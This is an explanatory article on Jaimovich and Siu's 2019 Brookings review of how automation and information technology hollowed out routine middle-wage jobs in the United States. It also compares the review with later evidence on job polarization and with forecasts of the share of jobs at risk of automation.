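# Jaimovich and Siu on How Automation and Information Technology Affect the Middle Class

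## The 2019 paper and how it defines middle-class jobs

Job polarization is a shift in the share of employment from middle-wage occupations to high-wage and low-wage ones. Economists have found it in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and other industrialized countries over roughly the last four decades. Most trace it mainly to machines and software that took over repetitive work in factories and offices. That work paid middling wages, so its decline raised questions about the middle class.

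In 2019 two macroeconomists, Nir Jaimovich of the University of Zurich and Henry Siu of the University of British Columbia, reviewed the research on that question in *How automation and other forms of IT affect the middle class* ("IT" is information technology). They wrote it for the Future of the Middle Class Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The initiative was a project on the quality of life of middle-class Americans, and Brookings lists it as inactive since June 2023. Jaimovich rejoined the economics department at UC San Diego in July 2022.

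The paper was one of three discussed at the Initiative's first conference on automation and the middle class, a private seminar. According to the summary in Brookings' *Automation, work, and skills*, Patricia Cortes and Jessica Pan wrote about the different risks that men and women face, and Paul Osterman wrote about training for adults. Jaimovich and Siu took the broadest subject, covering how technology had already affected middle-wage work in the United States and what economists could usefully tell policymakers about it.

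### The date, the plan and the subtitle

The cover is dated November 2017, which is almost certainly a mistake. Jaimovich and Siu cite papers from 2019 and official job projections for 2018 to 2028, and the Initiative launched in May 2018, as Reeves and Guyot (2018) mention in *Top ten 2018 reads on the Future of the Middle Class*. The Future of Work Hub, a research website, posted a notice of the paper in November 2019, which fits the references. The IPUMS bibliography, a list of research that uses a large archive of census and survey data, still gives the year as 2017.

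A second Brookings paper with a similar name, *The macroeconomics of automation*, presents the economic model that Jaimovich and Siu built with two colleagues. It comes from another of the Initiative's conferences, held on 12 December 2019. The review describes that model but does not develop it.

Jaimovich and Siu open the review with four decades of employment and wage trends, including what happened to the people who would once have held the disappearing jobs. They then weigh the causes, mainly comparing automation with trade and offshoring (moving tasks abroad). In the policy section, they explain why data alone cannot settle what governments should do and discuss several economic models that might help. The paper ends with a few pages of "Final Comments" on the future.

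The "estimates" in the subtitle, "Assessing the estimates", are nearly all measurements of the past, such as how far computer investment shifted pay between groups of workers, or how many jobs disappeared where firms installed robots. The word can mislead readers because in public debate it usually means forecasts of how many jobs machines will take. Brookings itself has used it that way, writing of "estimates of jobs at risk" in *How much will automation impact the middle class?* Jaimovich and Siu discuss forecasts only in one short passage of their final comments, and they give no number of threatened jobs. The economist who wrote the conference comments that Brookings published found the paper helpful as a summary of academic work but fairly called it "extremely cautious" about the likely future effects of automation.

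### How economists came to sort jobs by task

In the 1990s, economists had a simpler explanation for wages, called skill-biased technological change. They argued that computers made college graduates more productive, so employers paid them more even as the number of graduates grew. Under this theory, workers with less schooling should keep falling further behind.

Jaimovich and Siu recount that David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney showed in 2006 that the gap between the median wage and the 90th percentile had kept widening, while the gap between the median and the 10th percentile had stopped growing in the late 1980s and at times narrowed. The three economists also ranked occupations by their median hourly wage in 1980 and found that both low-paid and high-paid occupations had gained share of employment since 1990. Autor and David Dorn later plotted the same relationship for 1980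 to 2005 and found a U shape, with growth at the very bottom and from about the 60th percentile upward, and losses in between.

Ranking occupations by wages shows where the losses fell. To explain them, economists looked at what people do in these jobs, using a scheme that Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced in 2003. The scheme classifies an occupation as cognitive if the work is mainly mental and manual if it is mainly physical. It also classifies an occupation as routine if the work can be reduced to a fairly small set of specific, repetitive activities, each with well-defined instructions, and as non-routine if the work takes flexibility, creativity, problem-solving or dealing with people.

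The two questions divide jobs into four groups. The examples and official categories below come from *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, a working paper that Jaimovich and Siu issued in 2012 and revised in 2018. They took the employment figures in the Brookings review from the same paper.

| Group | Official categories | Examples | Usual wage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | Management, business and financial; professional | Physicians, financial analysts, computer programmers, public relations managers, economists | High |
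| Routine cognitive | Sales; office and administrative support | Secretaries, bank tellers, retail salespeople, travel agents, mail clerks, data entry keyers | Middle |
| Routine manual | Production; transport and material moving; construction and extraction; installation, maintenance and repair | Machine operators, assemblers, mechanics, dressmakers, meat processing workers | Middle |
| Non-routine manual | Service occupations | Janitors, gardeners, bartenders, manicurists, home care aides | Low |

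Jaimovich and Siu leave out farm workers, and they usually combine the two routine groups because both are in the middle of the wage distribution.

Routine work is suited to machines because it follows well-defined instructions, much like a computer program. Software can store, sort and retrieve information, which was much of the job of a typist or a travel agent. An industrial robot can repeat a weld on a production line, where engineers control the surroundings. Gardens and nurseries cannot be controlled in this way, so landscapers and child care workers kept their tasks, even though those tasks are not considered intellectually demanding. At the other end of the skill range, physicians and senior managers were safe, at least in 2019, because their work depended on discretion. Jaimovich and Siu call this pattern routine-biased technical change. Brookings' summary classifies their paper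 as being about skill-biased change, which obscures their point that the lowest-paid jobs are also hard to automate.

These jobs paid middling wages, according to the business news site Quartz, because work such as operating machines or running an office takes significant training but little critical thinking once learned. The training kept some people out and held pay above that of cleaners. The work did not require a degree, and it paid less than the professions.

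The scheme is coarse, and some placements are debatable. Police officers are counted as low-wage service workers because the official statistics put protective services there, whereas Autor and Dorn group public safety with managers and professionals. Classifying drivers, builders and mechanics as routine workers is a bigger problem. Autor and Dorn's index scores occupations by how far routine tasks outweigh other tasks, and these jobs fall outside its routine group because they also involve so much non-routine physical work. Jaimovich and Siu tested the narrower definition in their working paper and still found routine job losses concentrated around recessions, but the narrower group is much smaller. In the official figures for the third quarter of 2026, the broad definition covers about 39 percent of workers outside farming. Without transport, construction and repair, it would cover about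 24 percent.

It is also unclear whether retail salespeople belong in the middle group. Jaimovich and Siu count salespeople as routine, middle-wage workers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes much of the comparative research, classifies retail sales assistants as low-skill, along with janitors and home care workers. Sales occupations employ about one in eleven American workers, so this difference affects any comparison between Jaimovich and Siu's research and the OECD's.

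### From 56 percent of jobs to about 40

The review's main exhibit is a chart of how each group's share of employment changed between 1982 and 2017. According to its labels, the non-routine cognitive share rose from 29 to 40 percent, the non-routine manual share rose from 15 to 19 percent, and the routine share fell from 56 to 40 percent. However, Jaimovich and Siu give the 2017 routine share as 42 percent in the working paper from which they took the chart.

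The chart's bars support the higher number. They show the routine share shrinking by 4.5 percent from 1982 to 1992, by 6.7 percent in the next decade and by 13.5 percent from 2002 to 2017. Because these are percentages of the share itself, they imply a 2017 share of about 43 percent (56 × 0.955 × 0.933 × 0.865). The same calculation for non-routine manual work gives 17 percent in 2017, but the chart's label is 19.

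| Share of employment (percent) | 1982 | 2017, chart label | 2017, from the chart's bars | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 29 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Routine | 56 | 40 | 43 | 39 |
| Non-routine manual | 15 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

The last column applies the paper's grouping to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*. The comparison is rough because the Bureau changed its occupation codes in 2020. The discrepancy of two or three points matters because the decline of routine work after 2017 nearly stopped if measured from 40 percent, but continued at close to its earlier pace if measured from 42 or 43 percent. Given the bars, the second reading is more likely. On either reading, the low-wage group has not grown since 2017, so the recent shift has been toward the top of the wage distribution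 and fits only half of the definition of polarization.

A falling share can also mislead, since it may only mean that other kinds of work grew faster. Jaimovich and Siu therefore mostly track per capita employment, the number of people employed divided by the adult population. They report changes in log points. One log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm.

A town with 1,000 adults, 300 of them in routine jobs, has per capita routine employment of 0.30. If the town grows to 1,200 adults and still has 300 routine jobs, the figure falls to 0.25, because routine work now employs a smaller share of adults. That is a fall of 17 percent, or 18 log points, since 100 × ln(0.25/0.30) is about −18. Economists like log points because successive changes can be added together, which isn't true of percentages. The two measures are almost equal for small changes but differ more for large ones.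 American per capita routine employment fell by 29 log points between 1990 and 2017, which is about 25 percent.

### Middle-wage jobs and middle-class households

Jaimovich and Siu write that routine occupations tend to occupy the middle of the wage distribution "and are, thus, 'middleclass jobs'". The paper contains no other definition of the middle class. The "thus" is important because it marks an inference from an occupation's pay to the social position of the people in it.

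Most people who study the middle class start from households. The United States has no official definition, and *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper Middle Class* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, cites a Brookings count of twelve definitions in use; nine in ten Americans meet at least one of them. The Initiative that hosted Jaimovich and Siu had chosen its own definition a year before their 2019 paper. In *There are many definitions of "middle class"*, Reeves and Guyot (2018) chose the middle 60 percent of households by income, then $37,000 to $147,000 for a household of three. They also considered class markers such as education and occupation, and noted that occupations are hard to rank across industries.

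A person with a middle-wage job doesn't necessarily live in a middle-class household. A secretary who is married to a surgeon has a middle-wage job but lives in a high-income household, while two cleaners who live together have low-wage jobs but may well earn more than $37,000 between them. Under the Initiative's definition, the middle class is always 60 percent of households, though its share of national income can shrink. Reeves and Guyot report that this share, before taxes and transfers, fell from half in 1979 to 40 percent in 2014.

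Across countries, the loss of middle-wage jobs has had little effect on the number of middle-income households. *Where have the middle class jobs gone?*, from the OECD, defines the middle-income class as households with between 75 and 200 percent of the median disposable income. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2010s, the share of employment in middle-skill occupations fell by an average of 8 percentage points in 21 countries, while the share in high-skill occupations rose by 10. The size of the middle-income class barely changed because many of the additional high-skill workers lived in middle-income households. Over the same period, middle-skill workers fell from 41 to 32 percent of the workers in that class, and high-skill workers rose from 35 to 47 percent. *Job polarisation and the middle class*, an OECD working paper on 18 countries, also finds that polarization did not reduce the share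 of middle-income households. It attributes most of the change in that share to shifts in the likelihood that a given kind of job puts a household in the middle-income class.

The United States is a partial exception. The OECD lists it with Greece and Hungary as a country where growth in high-skill jobs did not make up for the loss of middle-skill jobs, and where low-skill jobs grew most. This does not fit easily with Jaimovich and Siu's figures, in which high-wage work's share of jobs rose eleven points and low-wage work's rose at most four. The OECD covers a shorter period and counts sales as low-skill, which may explain part of the gap. Yet the OECD also finds that the American working households missing from the middle-income class are mostly in the class above it.

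## The evidence that routine jobs disappeared, and why

The fall in routine work is the best documented part of job polarization. Jaimovich and Siu tracked routine employment per capita month by month from 1967 to 2017. It held roughly steady until the late 1980s, peaked in 1990 and then fell by 29 log points. For every 100 adults, about eight fewer had a routine job in 2017 than in 1990.

### Losses in recessions, and no rebound

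Per capita routine employment fell in three steps. It dropped 3.5 percent leading up to the trough of the 1991 recession and another 1.8 percent in the next two years, then stayed nearly flat until 2001. It fell 6.2 percent in the two years around the 2001 trough and 11.3 percent in the two years around the 2009 trough. It had not recovered by the end of 2017.

Jaimovich and Siu calculate that 88 percent of the decline happened within a "12 month window" of recessions. Each window runs from six months before a recession begins to six months after it ends, so it lasts twelve months longer than the recession itself. For the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, the window lasts two and a half years. The three windows together cover about 70 of the 336 months from 1990 to 2017, or about a fifth of the time.

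Recessions also hit routine work hardest before 1990. In the downturns of 1970 and 1975, routine jobs made up 97 percent of per capita job losses. But routine employment then began to recover within seven months of the trough. After 1990 it didn't, and the United States began to have jobless recoveries, in which output grows while employment keeps falling. Total employment per capita fell for 17, 23 and 23 months after the last three troughs, compared with two to six months after the three earlier ones, even though output recovered about as fast as before.

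Jaimovich and Siu tested the connection with an accounting exercise. For each of the three recent recoveries, they kept the actual path of non-routine employment but replaced that of routine employment with the average rebound after the 1970, 1975 and 1982 recessions, scaled to the size of the recent fall. In this scenario, total employment turned up 5, 5 and 7 months after the three troughs. When they instead gave non-routine jobs their earlier rebound, there was no clear recovery. The exercise shows which jobs were missing, but not why employers stopped refilling them. It also assumes that non-routine employment would have followed the same path if firms had rehired their clerks and machine operators, which is doubtful if some of those workers took service jobs instead.

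Manufacturing accounts for only 37 percent of the lost routine jobs, or about three of the eight lost per 100 adults, so factory closures cannot explain most of the loss. Construction accounts for 6 percent. Jaimovich and Siu also repeated their exercise assuming that only manufacturing rebounded as it had after earlier recessions. In that scenario, total employment was still below its trough level two years after the 2001 and 2009 recessions ended.

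The link between routine work and jobless recoveries is weaker outside the United States. In 14 European countries, Jaimovich and Siu found that employment typically grew in the year after a recession before 1990 and typically kept shrinking after 1990. That shows only that recoveries changed at about the time polarization began. In 2017, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested the link more closely by comparing industries. They found that industries with more routine work had slower job recoveries in the United States, but found no significant difference in the other industrialized countries they studied. Because the data cover industries rather than occupations, they may miss some of the effect. A separate study did reproduce the American pattern in Japan. Jaimovich and Siu accept that the international case needs more work.

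### The people who would have held these jobs

In *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (working paper 2016, journal article 2017), Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu divided Americans aged 20 to 64 into 24 groups by age, education and sex to find out who lost routine work. Routine employment can fall because the groups that usually do such work shrink, or because people within a group become less likely to do it.

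Men in their twenties with only a high school diploma show both effects. In 1979 they made up 6.3 percent of the working-age population, and 61 percent of them did routine manual work. By 2014 they made up 3.8 percent, and 35 percent of them did such work. The share of the population in routine manual jobs fell by 8.1 percentage points, and this group accounted for 2.5 of them, nearly a third. The group's shrinking size alone would have lowered the share by 1.5 points, and the lower chance of holding such a job alone by about 1.7. These add up to more than 2.5 because the lower chance applied to fewer men.

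Across all groups, the lower chance of holding a routine job mattered more than population change, which explains about a third of the fall. The losses were also narrowly concentrated:

- In routine manual work, men who had not finished high school and men under 50 with only a high school diploma account for 94 percent of the decline.
- In routine cognitive work, women under 50 with a high school diploma or some college account for 62 percent of the drop that came from lower chances of holding such a job.

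None of these groups became more likely to hold a high-wage job. The men mostly stopped working, while the women split more evenly between service jobs and not working.

A simpler comparison from *The macroeconomics of automation* shows the same pattern. It covers men aged 18 to 65 without a college degree and counts unemployed men under their last occupation. The routine row below is what remains after subtracting the other three rows.

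| Men without a college degree (percent) | 1989 | 2017 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 59.1 | 48.8 | −10.3 |
| Non-participation | 15.1 | 23.1 | +8.0 |
| Non-routine manual work | 11.1 | 14.3 | +3.2 |
| Non-routine cognitive work | 14.7 | 13.8 | −0.9 |

The share of these men doing routine work fell by 10.3 percentage points from its 1989 level of 59.1 percent, a decline of about 17 percent. Out of every 100 men, about eight more were outside the labor force and three more did service work.

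The table compares two different sets of men. The share of people without a degree fell from 76 to 70 percent, so those who remained may have had worse prospects in any period. Jaimovich and his co-authors checked this with surveys that include a test of cognitive ability. Among men of about 29 with fairly low scores, routine work fell by 16 percent between 1989–90 and 2012–13. About half of that decline was offset by a rise in service work and about half by a rise in not working. The change in who gets a degree therefore doesn't fully explain the decline, but non-participation plays a larger role in the main sample partly because that sample includes older men.

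The 2019 review cites research by Matias Cortes and colleagues showing that most of the decline in routine work since the late 1980s came from fewer people entering it, especially from unemployment or from outside the labor force. The change was largest for people in their twenties and early thirties. The men affected were typically young men who would once have found production-line jobs, rather than laid-off factory workers.

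When people did leave routine jobs, the kind of work they moved into depended on their ability. Cortes tracked about 6,000 male heads of household between 1976 and 2007. The most able tended to move up into professional and managerial work, and the least able down into service work. Those who stayed in routine jobs saw the pay advantage of those jobs over service jobs shrink by 17 percent.

Evidence from local labor markets supports the link between the loss of routine jobs and non-participation. Tüzemen (2019), in *Disappearing Routine Occupations and Declining Prime-Age Labor Force Participation*, compared commuting zones, areas where people live and work. Between 1990 and 2016, participation among people aged 25 to 54 fell 1.6 percentage points more in zones with large losses of routine work (the 25th percentile) than in zones with small losses (the 75th). Most of this difference was among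 people without a bachelor's degree. The estimates cover routine jobs lost for any reason, and Tüzemen names both technology and trade with China as causes.

### Automation against trade

Three of the studies in the review try to separate the possible causes. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons used data on 16 European countries from 1993 to 2010. They scored each occupation on how routine it was and on how easily a firm could move the work abroad. The two scores often differ. Office clerks do very routine work that is hard to offshore, while engineers do non-routine work that is easy to offshore. Occupations that were more routine grew more slowly. Once they took routineness into account, offshorability had almost no effect on growth.

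This is good evidence against offshoring as the main cause, at least in Europe. It is weaker evidence for automation, because a routineness score measures how easily machines could do a job, not whether firms bought the machines. Cortes and colleagues point out that most studies in the field have this limitation.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared the effects of importing finished goods with those of automation, which they could do because the two affected different parts of the United States. The places most exposed to Chinese competition made furniture, toys and clothing. Those most exposed to automation, because they had the most routine work, included some car-making areas but also New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, which had many office workers. Employment and labor force participation grew more weakly in places exposed to Chinese imports. Places exposed to automation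 had no significant loss of total employment, but their workers shifted from production and clerical jobs into non-routine ones.

That result complicates the explanation of why men left the labor force. If automation only moves people between occupations, something else must have pushed these men out of work, and Chinese imports are a good candidate. But the evidence on automation is mixed. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who also compared commuting zones, found three to six fewer workers for each additional industrial robot.

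Paul Gaggl and Greg Wright had the cleanest design. From 2000 to 2004, the British government gave only small firms a 100 percent tax incentive to invest in information and communication technology. Firms just below the size limit were otherwise much like firms just above it, so differences between them probably came from the technology. The investment raised productivity, earnings and total employment. The gains went to workers in non-routine cognitive jobs, and routine cognitive work declined. The study shows that computers caused the shift the theory predicts, though only among small firms over a few years.

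Evidence from Mexico also counts against offshoring as an explanation. If American firms had moved their welding and assembly jobs there, those occupations should have grown in Mexico as they shrank in the United States. Cortes and Diego Morris found that they shrank in both countries.

### How much automation explains

Jaimovich and Siu overstate the case when they write in the review that the economics profession is "unanimous" in naming technological change and automation as the primary factor in the loss of routine jobs. They also say they know of no study that divides the lost jobs between automation and globalization, and their own models leave much of the change unexplained.

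In Cortes and colleagues' model, people with little education choose between routine work, service work and no job. They assumed that automation capital could replace routine workers perfectly, the assumption most favorable to automation as an explanation of the data. They measured this capital by the stock of information and communication technology, which by 2014 was about 2.7 times what it would have been with steady growth.

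The model had to match two changes in the hardest-hit groups between 1989 and 2014. Their employment rate fell from 72.7 to 64.9 percent, and the share of their workers in service jobs rose from 18.4 to 30.9 percent. In the main version, automation explained at most about half of the shift into service jobs, and in that case it explained just under a third of the fall in employment. When the economists made people in the model more responsive to wages in deciding whether to work, automation explained about half of both changes.

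The model has trouble producing both the move into service jobs and the move out of work. Service jobs can absorb many former routine workers only if wages there hold up as people arrive, but then few people have a reason to stop working. To match both changes, the economists needed technology capital at about seven times its trend level. They concluded that automation alone accounts for "a relatively small portion" of the combined change, but gave no single percentage.

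By 2021 the estimate of automation's share looked much higher. *The macroeconomics of automation* estimates that a fall in the price of automation capital reduces the chance that a less-skilled person does routine work by 10 percent. The observed fall among men was 17 percent, so automation explains a little under 60 percent of the decline. Trade and other causes could explain the rest.

The two results differ partly because the 10 percent figure covers only the fall in routine work, while the earlier model was also meant to explain where people went. The later model also starts from the price of equipment, which fell by 68 percent between 1989 and 2017, and lets firms decide how much to buy. The earlier one took the amount of equipment as given and counted only growth above trend.

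The 2021 model also treats non-participation differently. Jaimovich and his co-authors chose its settings so that 65 percent of the fall in routine work would turn into non-participation and the rest into service work, as in the data. The model therefore cannot serve as independent evidence that automation drove people out of the labor force, and Jaimovich and his co-authors say they cannot establish that causal link. The 60 percent is best read as the model's estimate of automation's part in the loss of routine jobs.

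### Whether low-wage work really grew

Hunt and Nunn (2019) raise a more basic objection to polarization itself. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, they argue that an occupation's average wage is a poor guide to what individual workers earn. They calculate that 86 percent of the rise in American wage inequality from 1973 to 2018 occurred within occupations. In 1983, only three of 330 occupations had average pay at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages, so ranking occupations by average pay barely captures the worst-paid workers.

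Hunt and Nunn instead sorted workers by their own hourly pay, using wage bands that were fixed after adjusting for inflation. The middle bands shrank and the top band grew strongly, as in the usual account, but the bottom band shrank slightly. Women moved into higher bands through most of the period. Men moved into lower bands in the 1980s and partly recovered between 1992 and 2003.

Even by the standard method, Hunt and Nunn find that low-wage occupations gained share only from 2002 to 2012. They attribute the growth that others found in the 1990s to a change in the official occupation codes in 2000. Because computers and rising inequality both arrived well before 2002, they conclude that automation cannot explain both polarization and inequality. The paper appeared in *Labour Economics* in 2022, retitled "Has U.S. employment really polarized?"

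Jaimovich and Siu's chart supports them on the timing, since it shows that nearly all the growth at the bottom of the wage scale came after 2002. The non-routine manual share grew by 0.8 percent from 1982 to 1992, by 1.3 percent in the next decade and by 10.4 percent from 2002 to 2017.

This criticism doesn't undermine the finding that routine jobs disappeared, which doesn't depend on what happened to low-wage work. It does more to weaken the inference that middle-class pay disappeared too. Hunt and Nunn's results are still discouraging for people without degrees. They acknowledge that employment among workers without a college education, considered separately, has been polarizing, and they estimate that the lowest wage band would have grown considerably if Americans had not become older and better educated since 1979.

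In Brookings' *Comments on "How automation and other forms of IT affect the middle class"*, the conference discussant complained that the review gave this work "very little attention" and called its treatment of polarization "a bit one-sided", which seems fair given the word "unanimous". The discussant also wrote that Jaimovich and Siu never acknowledge the role of institutions, such as unions, as distinct from markets. The published review does cite research on the decline of unions, but only in a footnote about wages. The subject deserved more space, since Hunt and Nunn found that union decline pushed men noticeably down the wage bands.

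### What has happened since 2016

Polarization, in which low-paid and high-paid work both grow while the middle shrinks, seems to have stopped. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) divided occupations into low-, middle- and high-paid groups. They found polarization from 2000 to 2010 and a weaker version of it up to 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the low-paid and middle-paid groups each lost about two percentage points of employment share, and the high-paid group gained slightly more than four. They call this skill upgrading. Their groups are based on the average pay in each occupation, so Hunt and Nunn's objection applies here too.

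Routine work kept declining in these years. Office and administrative jobs lost 22 percent of their employment share between 2012 and 2022, and the country had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013. Deming and colleagues attribute the retail losses mainly to online shopping. Growth in low-paid service jobs also stalled after 2010, which was new. The researchers think rising wages for low-paid work and a shortage of workers explain the stall better than technology does. The official figures for 2026 fit the same pattern, because only the high-wage group has gained share since 2017.

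Routine jobs also don't appear to have recovered after the 2020 recession. Before it, the decline had paused, as it had between earlier recessions. In Tüzemen's data, 32 percent of people aged 25 to 54 had a routine job in both 2015 and 2018. The routine share of all employment fell from about 42 percent in 2017 to 39 percent in 2026. Per capita routine employment could have held steady only if the proportion of adults in work had risen by about 8 percent, which would be a very large increase. These shares can't show whether the loss came in 2020 itself, as the earlier pattern would suggest, or gradually afterwards.

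## Forecasts of jobs at risk and how the authors read them

Jaimovich and Siu discussed the future only in their final comments. They expected automation to continue without slowing, and noted that people were already talking about driverless vehicles and the use of machine learning in radiology and pathology. They also cited three forecasts, from 2013, 2016 and 2018, of the share of jobs at high risk of automation, meaning an estimated probability above 70 percent. The 2013 forecast put 47 percent of American jobs in that group and the 2016 forecast put only 9 percent there, although both started from the same expert judgments.

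### How the forecasters reached their numbers

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) argued that machine learning was extending automation beyond routine work, because a computer with enough data could learn tasks that no programmer could write out as rules. They thought some work would remain hard to automate for another decade or two, including handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on understanding and influencing other people.

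They matched O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities each occupation requires, to 2010 employment figures for 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

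A statistical classifier then scored all 702 occupations. It used nine O\*NET ratings that measure the obstacles to automation, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. From the 70 labelled cases it learned a function *f* of those ratings and converted it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and an *f* of 2 gives about 88 percent. To check the method, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on a random half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.89 on average, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the experts could still have been consistently wrong about what computers would be able to do.

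Occupations with a probability of automation above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19 percent worked in medium-risk occupations (30 to 70 percent) and 33 percent in low-risk ones. Some individual scores are odd. The experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94 percent probability, and Frey and Osborne kept that score because they wanted the classifier to correct mistaken labels. Travel agents got 10 percent, even though Jaimovich and Siu use them as an example of workers whose tasks computers had already simplified.

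Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected that people with the same job title often do different work. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks individual workers what they do in their jobs, and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave each American worker in the survey the Frey and Osborne scores for that worker's occupation. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each worker matched several possible scores.
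2. They estimated how the scores varied with workers' tasks, education and other characteristics.
3. They gave more weight to the scores that best fitted each worker, and repeated the estimate until the weights settled.
4. They used the resulting equation to predict a separate risk for every worker in 21 countries.

By this method, 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries. The share ranged from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

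Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, extended the approach to 32 countries. They used more detailed occupational codes and kept closer to the obstacles the Oxford experts had identified. They put about 14 percent of jobs at high risk, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). A press report reposted on the blog beSpacific adds that another 32 percent had a 50 to 70 percent probability of being automated.

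The later forecasters reanalyzed the 2013 expert judgments about the technology rather than asking new experts, so any mistake in those judgments probably affects all three forecasts.

### Tasks and whole jobs

Jaimovich and Siu observe that the earlier forecasts were more alarmist than the later ones. The forecasts did fall from 47 percent, although the 2018 figure is higher than the 2016 one and covers more countries. Jaimovich and Siu say that distinguishing tasks from jobs helps explain the difference, because machines automate tasks and a job usually contains many of them.

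Jaimovich and Siu give the example of Tug, a robot that delivers food and drugs in hospitals. It could reduce the need for nurses and nursing assistants, but they think these jobs are at least as likely to change, with more time for emotional support and counseling.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people work as claims clerks. Twenty process forms all day and have a 92 percent risk of automation. The other 80 spend part of the day settling disputes with customers, which lowers their risk to 67 percent. The average for the occupation is 72 percent (0.2 × 92 + 0.8 × 67). A forecaster who scores the occupation as a whole will classify all 100 clerks as high risk, while one who scores each clerk separately will classify only 20 that way. The other 80 still face a substantial risk, just below the cutoff.

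Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but Arntz and colleagues counter that only 24 percent of these clerks do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92 percent, but only 4 percent do their job without either.

However, differences between workers cannot fully explain scores this high. If the average risk among 100 bookkeepers is 98 percent, at least 94 of them must be above the 70 percent cutoff. (With 93 at 100 percent and seven at exactly 70 percent, the average would be 97.9.) To move most bookkeepers out of the high-risk group, a forecaster must also lower the average. A lower average is justified if Frey and Osborne overlooked tasks that are hard to automate, but a change of statistical method can also produce one.

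### Whether the statistical model explains the gap

In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) tested the second possibility by surveying 35 experts in Austria, 21 from machine learning and AI and 14 from companies in fields such as construction, insurance and retail. For each of Austria's 100 most common occupations, the experts answered yes or no to whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over a significant part of its characteristic tasks within ten years.

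Stephany and Lorenz linked these answers to individual workers' tasks, using the same survey as Arntz and colleagues. They ran two kinds of model. One treated each occupation as a yes or no and left out occupations on which fewer than 75 percent of the experts agreed. The other used the share of experts who said yes, such as 61 percent for secretaries and 42 percent for shop assistants.

| Forecast | Country | Expert input to the model | Uses individual workers' tasks | Jobs at high risk (percent) |
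|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | United States | Yes or no | No | 47 |
| Arntz and colleagues | United States | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Yes | 9 |
| Arntz and colleagues | Austria | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Yes | 12 |
| Stephany and Lorenz | Austria | Yes or no | Yes | 45 or 46, depending on the classifier |
| Stephany and Lorenz | Austria | Share of experts saying yes | Yes | 12 |

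Both of Stephany and Lorenz's models took account of what individual workers do, yet one put almost four times as many jobs at high risk as the other. A model trained only on zeros and ones tends to give predictions near the two ends of the scale, so it puts many workers above 70 percent, while predictions from a model trained on shares cluster in the middle. Both models rank the broad occupational groups in nearly the same order, with clerical workers the most exposed. They conclude that the choice of model accounts for most of the disagreement between forecasters.

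The test is imperfect, partly because leaving out the occupations that divided the experts would itself push the yes-or-no results toward the extremes. The experts were also judging whether tasks would change significantly, which requires less than full automation. And Arntz and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's finished scores, which were already mostly very high or very low, rather than shares of expert opinion. Still, if attention to tasks were the main reason for the lower forecasts, the yes-or-no model should have produced a much lower figure than 45 percent. Jaimovich and Siu's distinction describes well how automation changes a workplace, but it probably explains only a small part of the drop from 47 percent to 9 percent.

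### Why jobs at risk are not jobs lost

Frey and Osborne write that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They estimated what the technology could do over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Whether an employer buys the technology also depends on wages, the price of equipment, the law and what customers will accept. The OECD, which published the two later forecasts, has cautioned that it is unclear how much of the estimated risk will come about.

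Firms can be slow to adopt new technology. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of German firms about "Industrie 4.0", a government project to digitize and connect industry. Only 18 percent of the firms were familiar with the idea, and 4 percent had started such a project or were about to.

Even when firms adopt a technology, employment may not fall. Workers can move to other tasks in the same job, lower prices can increase sales, and firms need workers to build and maintain the machines. Arntz and colleagues cite an estimate that, once these effects are included, computerization created a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

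The forecasts cannot be compared directly with the decline in routine work since 1990, which is a net change over a fixed period and has several causes, including trade. The 47 percent figure is a share of the jobs that existed in 2010, with no deadline and no allowance for new jobs. The forecast has not failed just because 47 percent of jobs have not disappeared, and not every lost clerical job is evidence that it was right.

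### What has happened to the predictions

Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would mainly replace low-skill and low-wage work, which would end job polarization. Polarization stopped around 2016, and office and administrative work, most of which they considered at risk, kept shrinking. But Deming and colleagues doubt that technology was the main reason low-paid service work stalled, so Frey and Osborne may have correctly predicted the end of polarization for partly the wrong reason.

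Retail is a difficult case for the argument about tasks. Arntz and colleagues treated face-to-face contact as protection against automation, and nearly all retail salespeople have such contact or work in groups. Yet retail sales jobs declined, mainly because customers moved to online shopping, which did not require machines to do what a salesperson does in a shop. A forecaster who looks only at the tasks within a job can miss this kind of loss.

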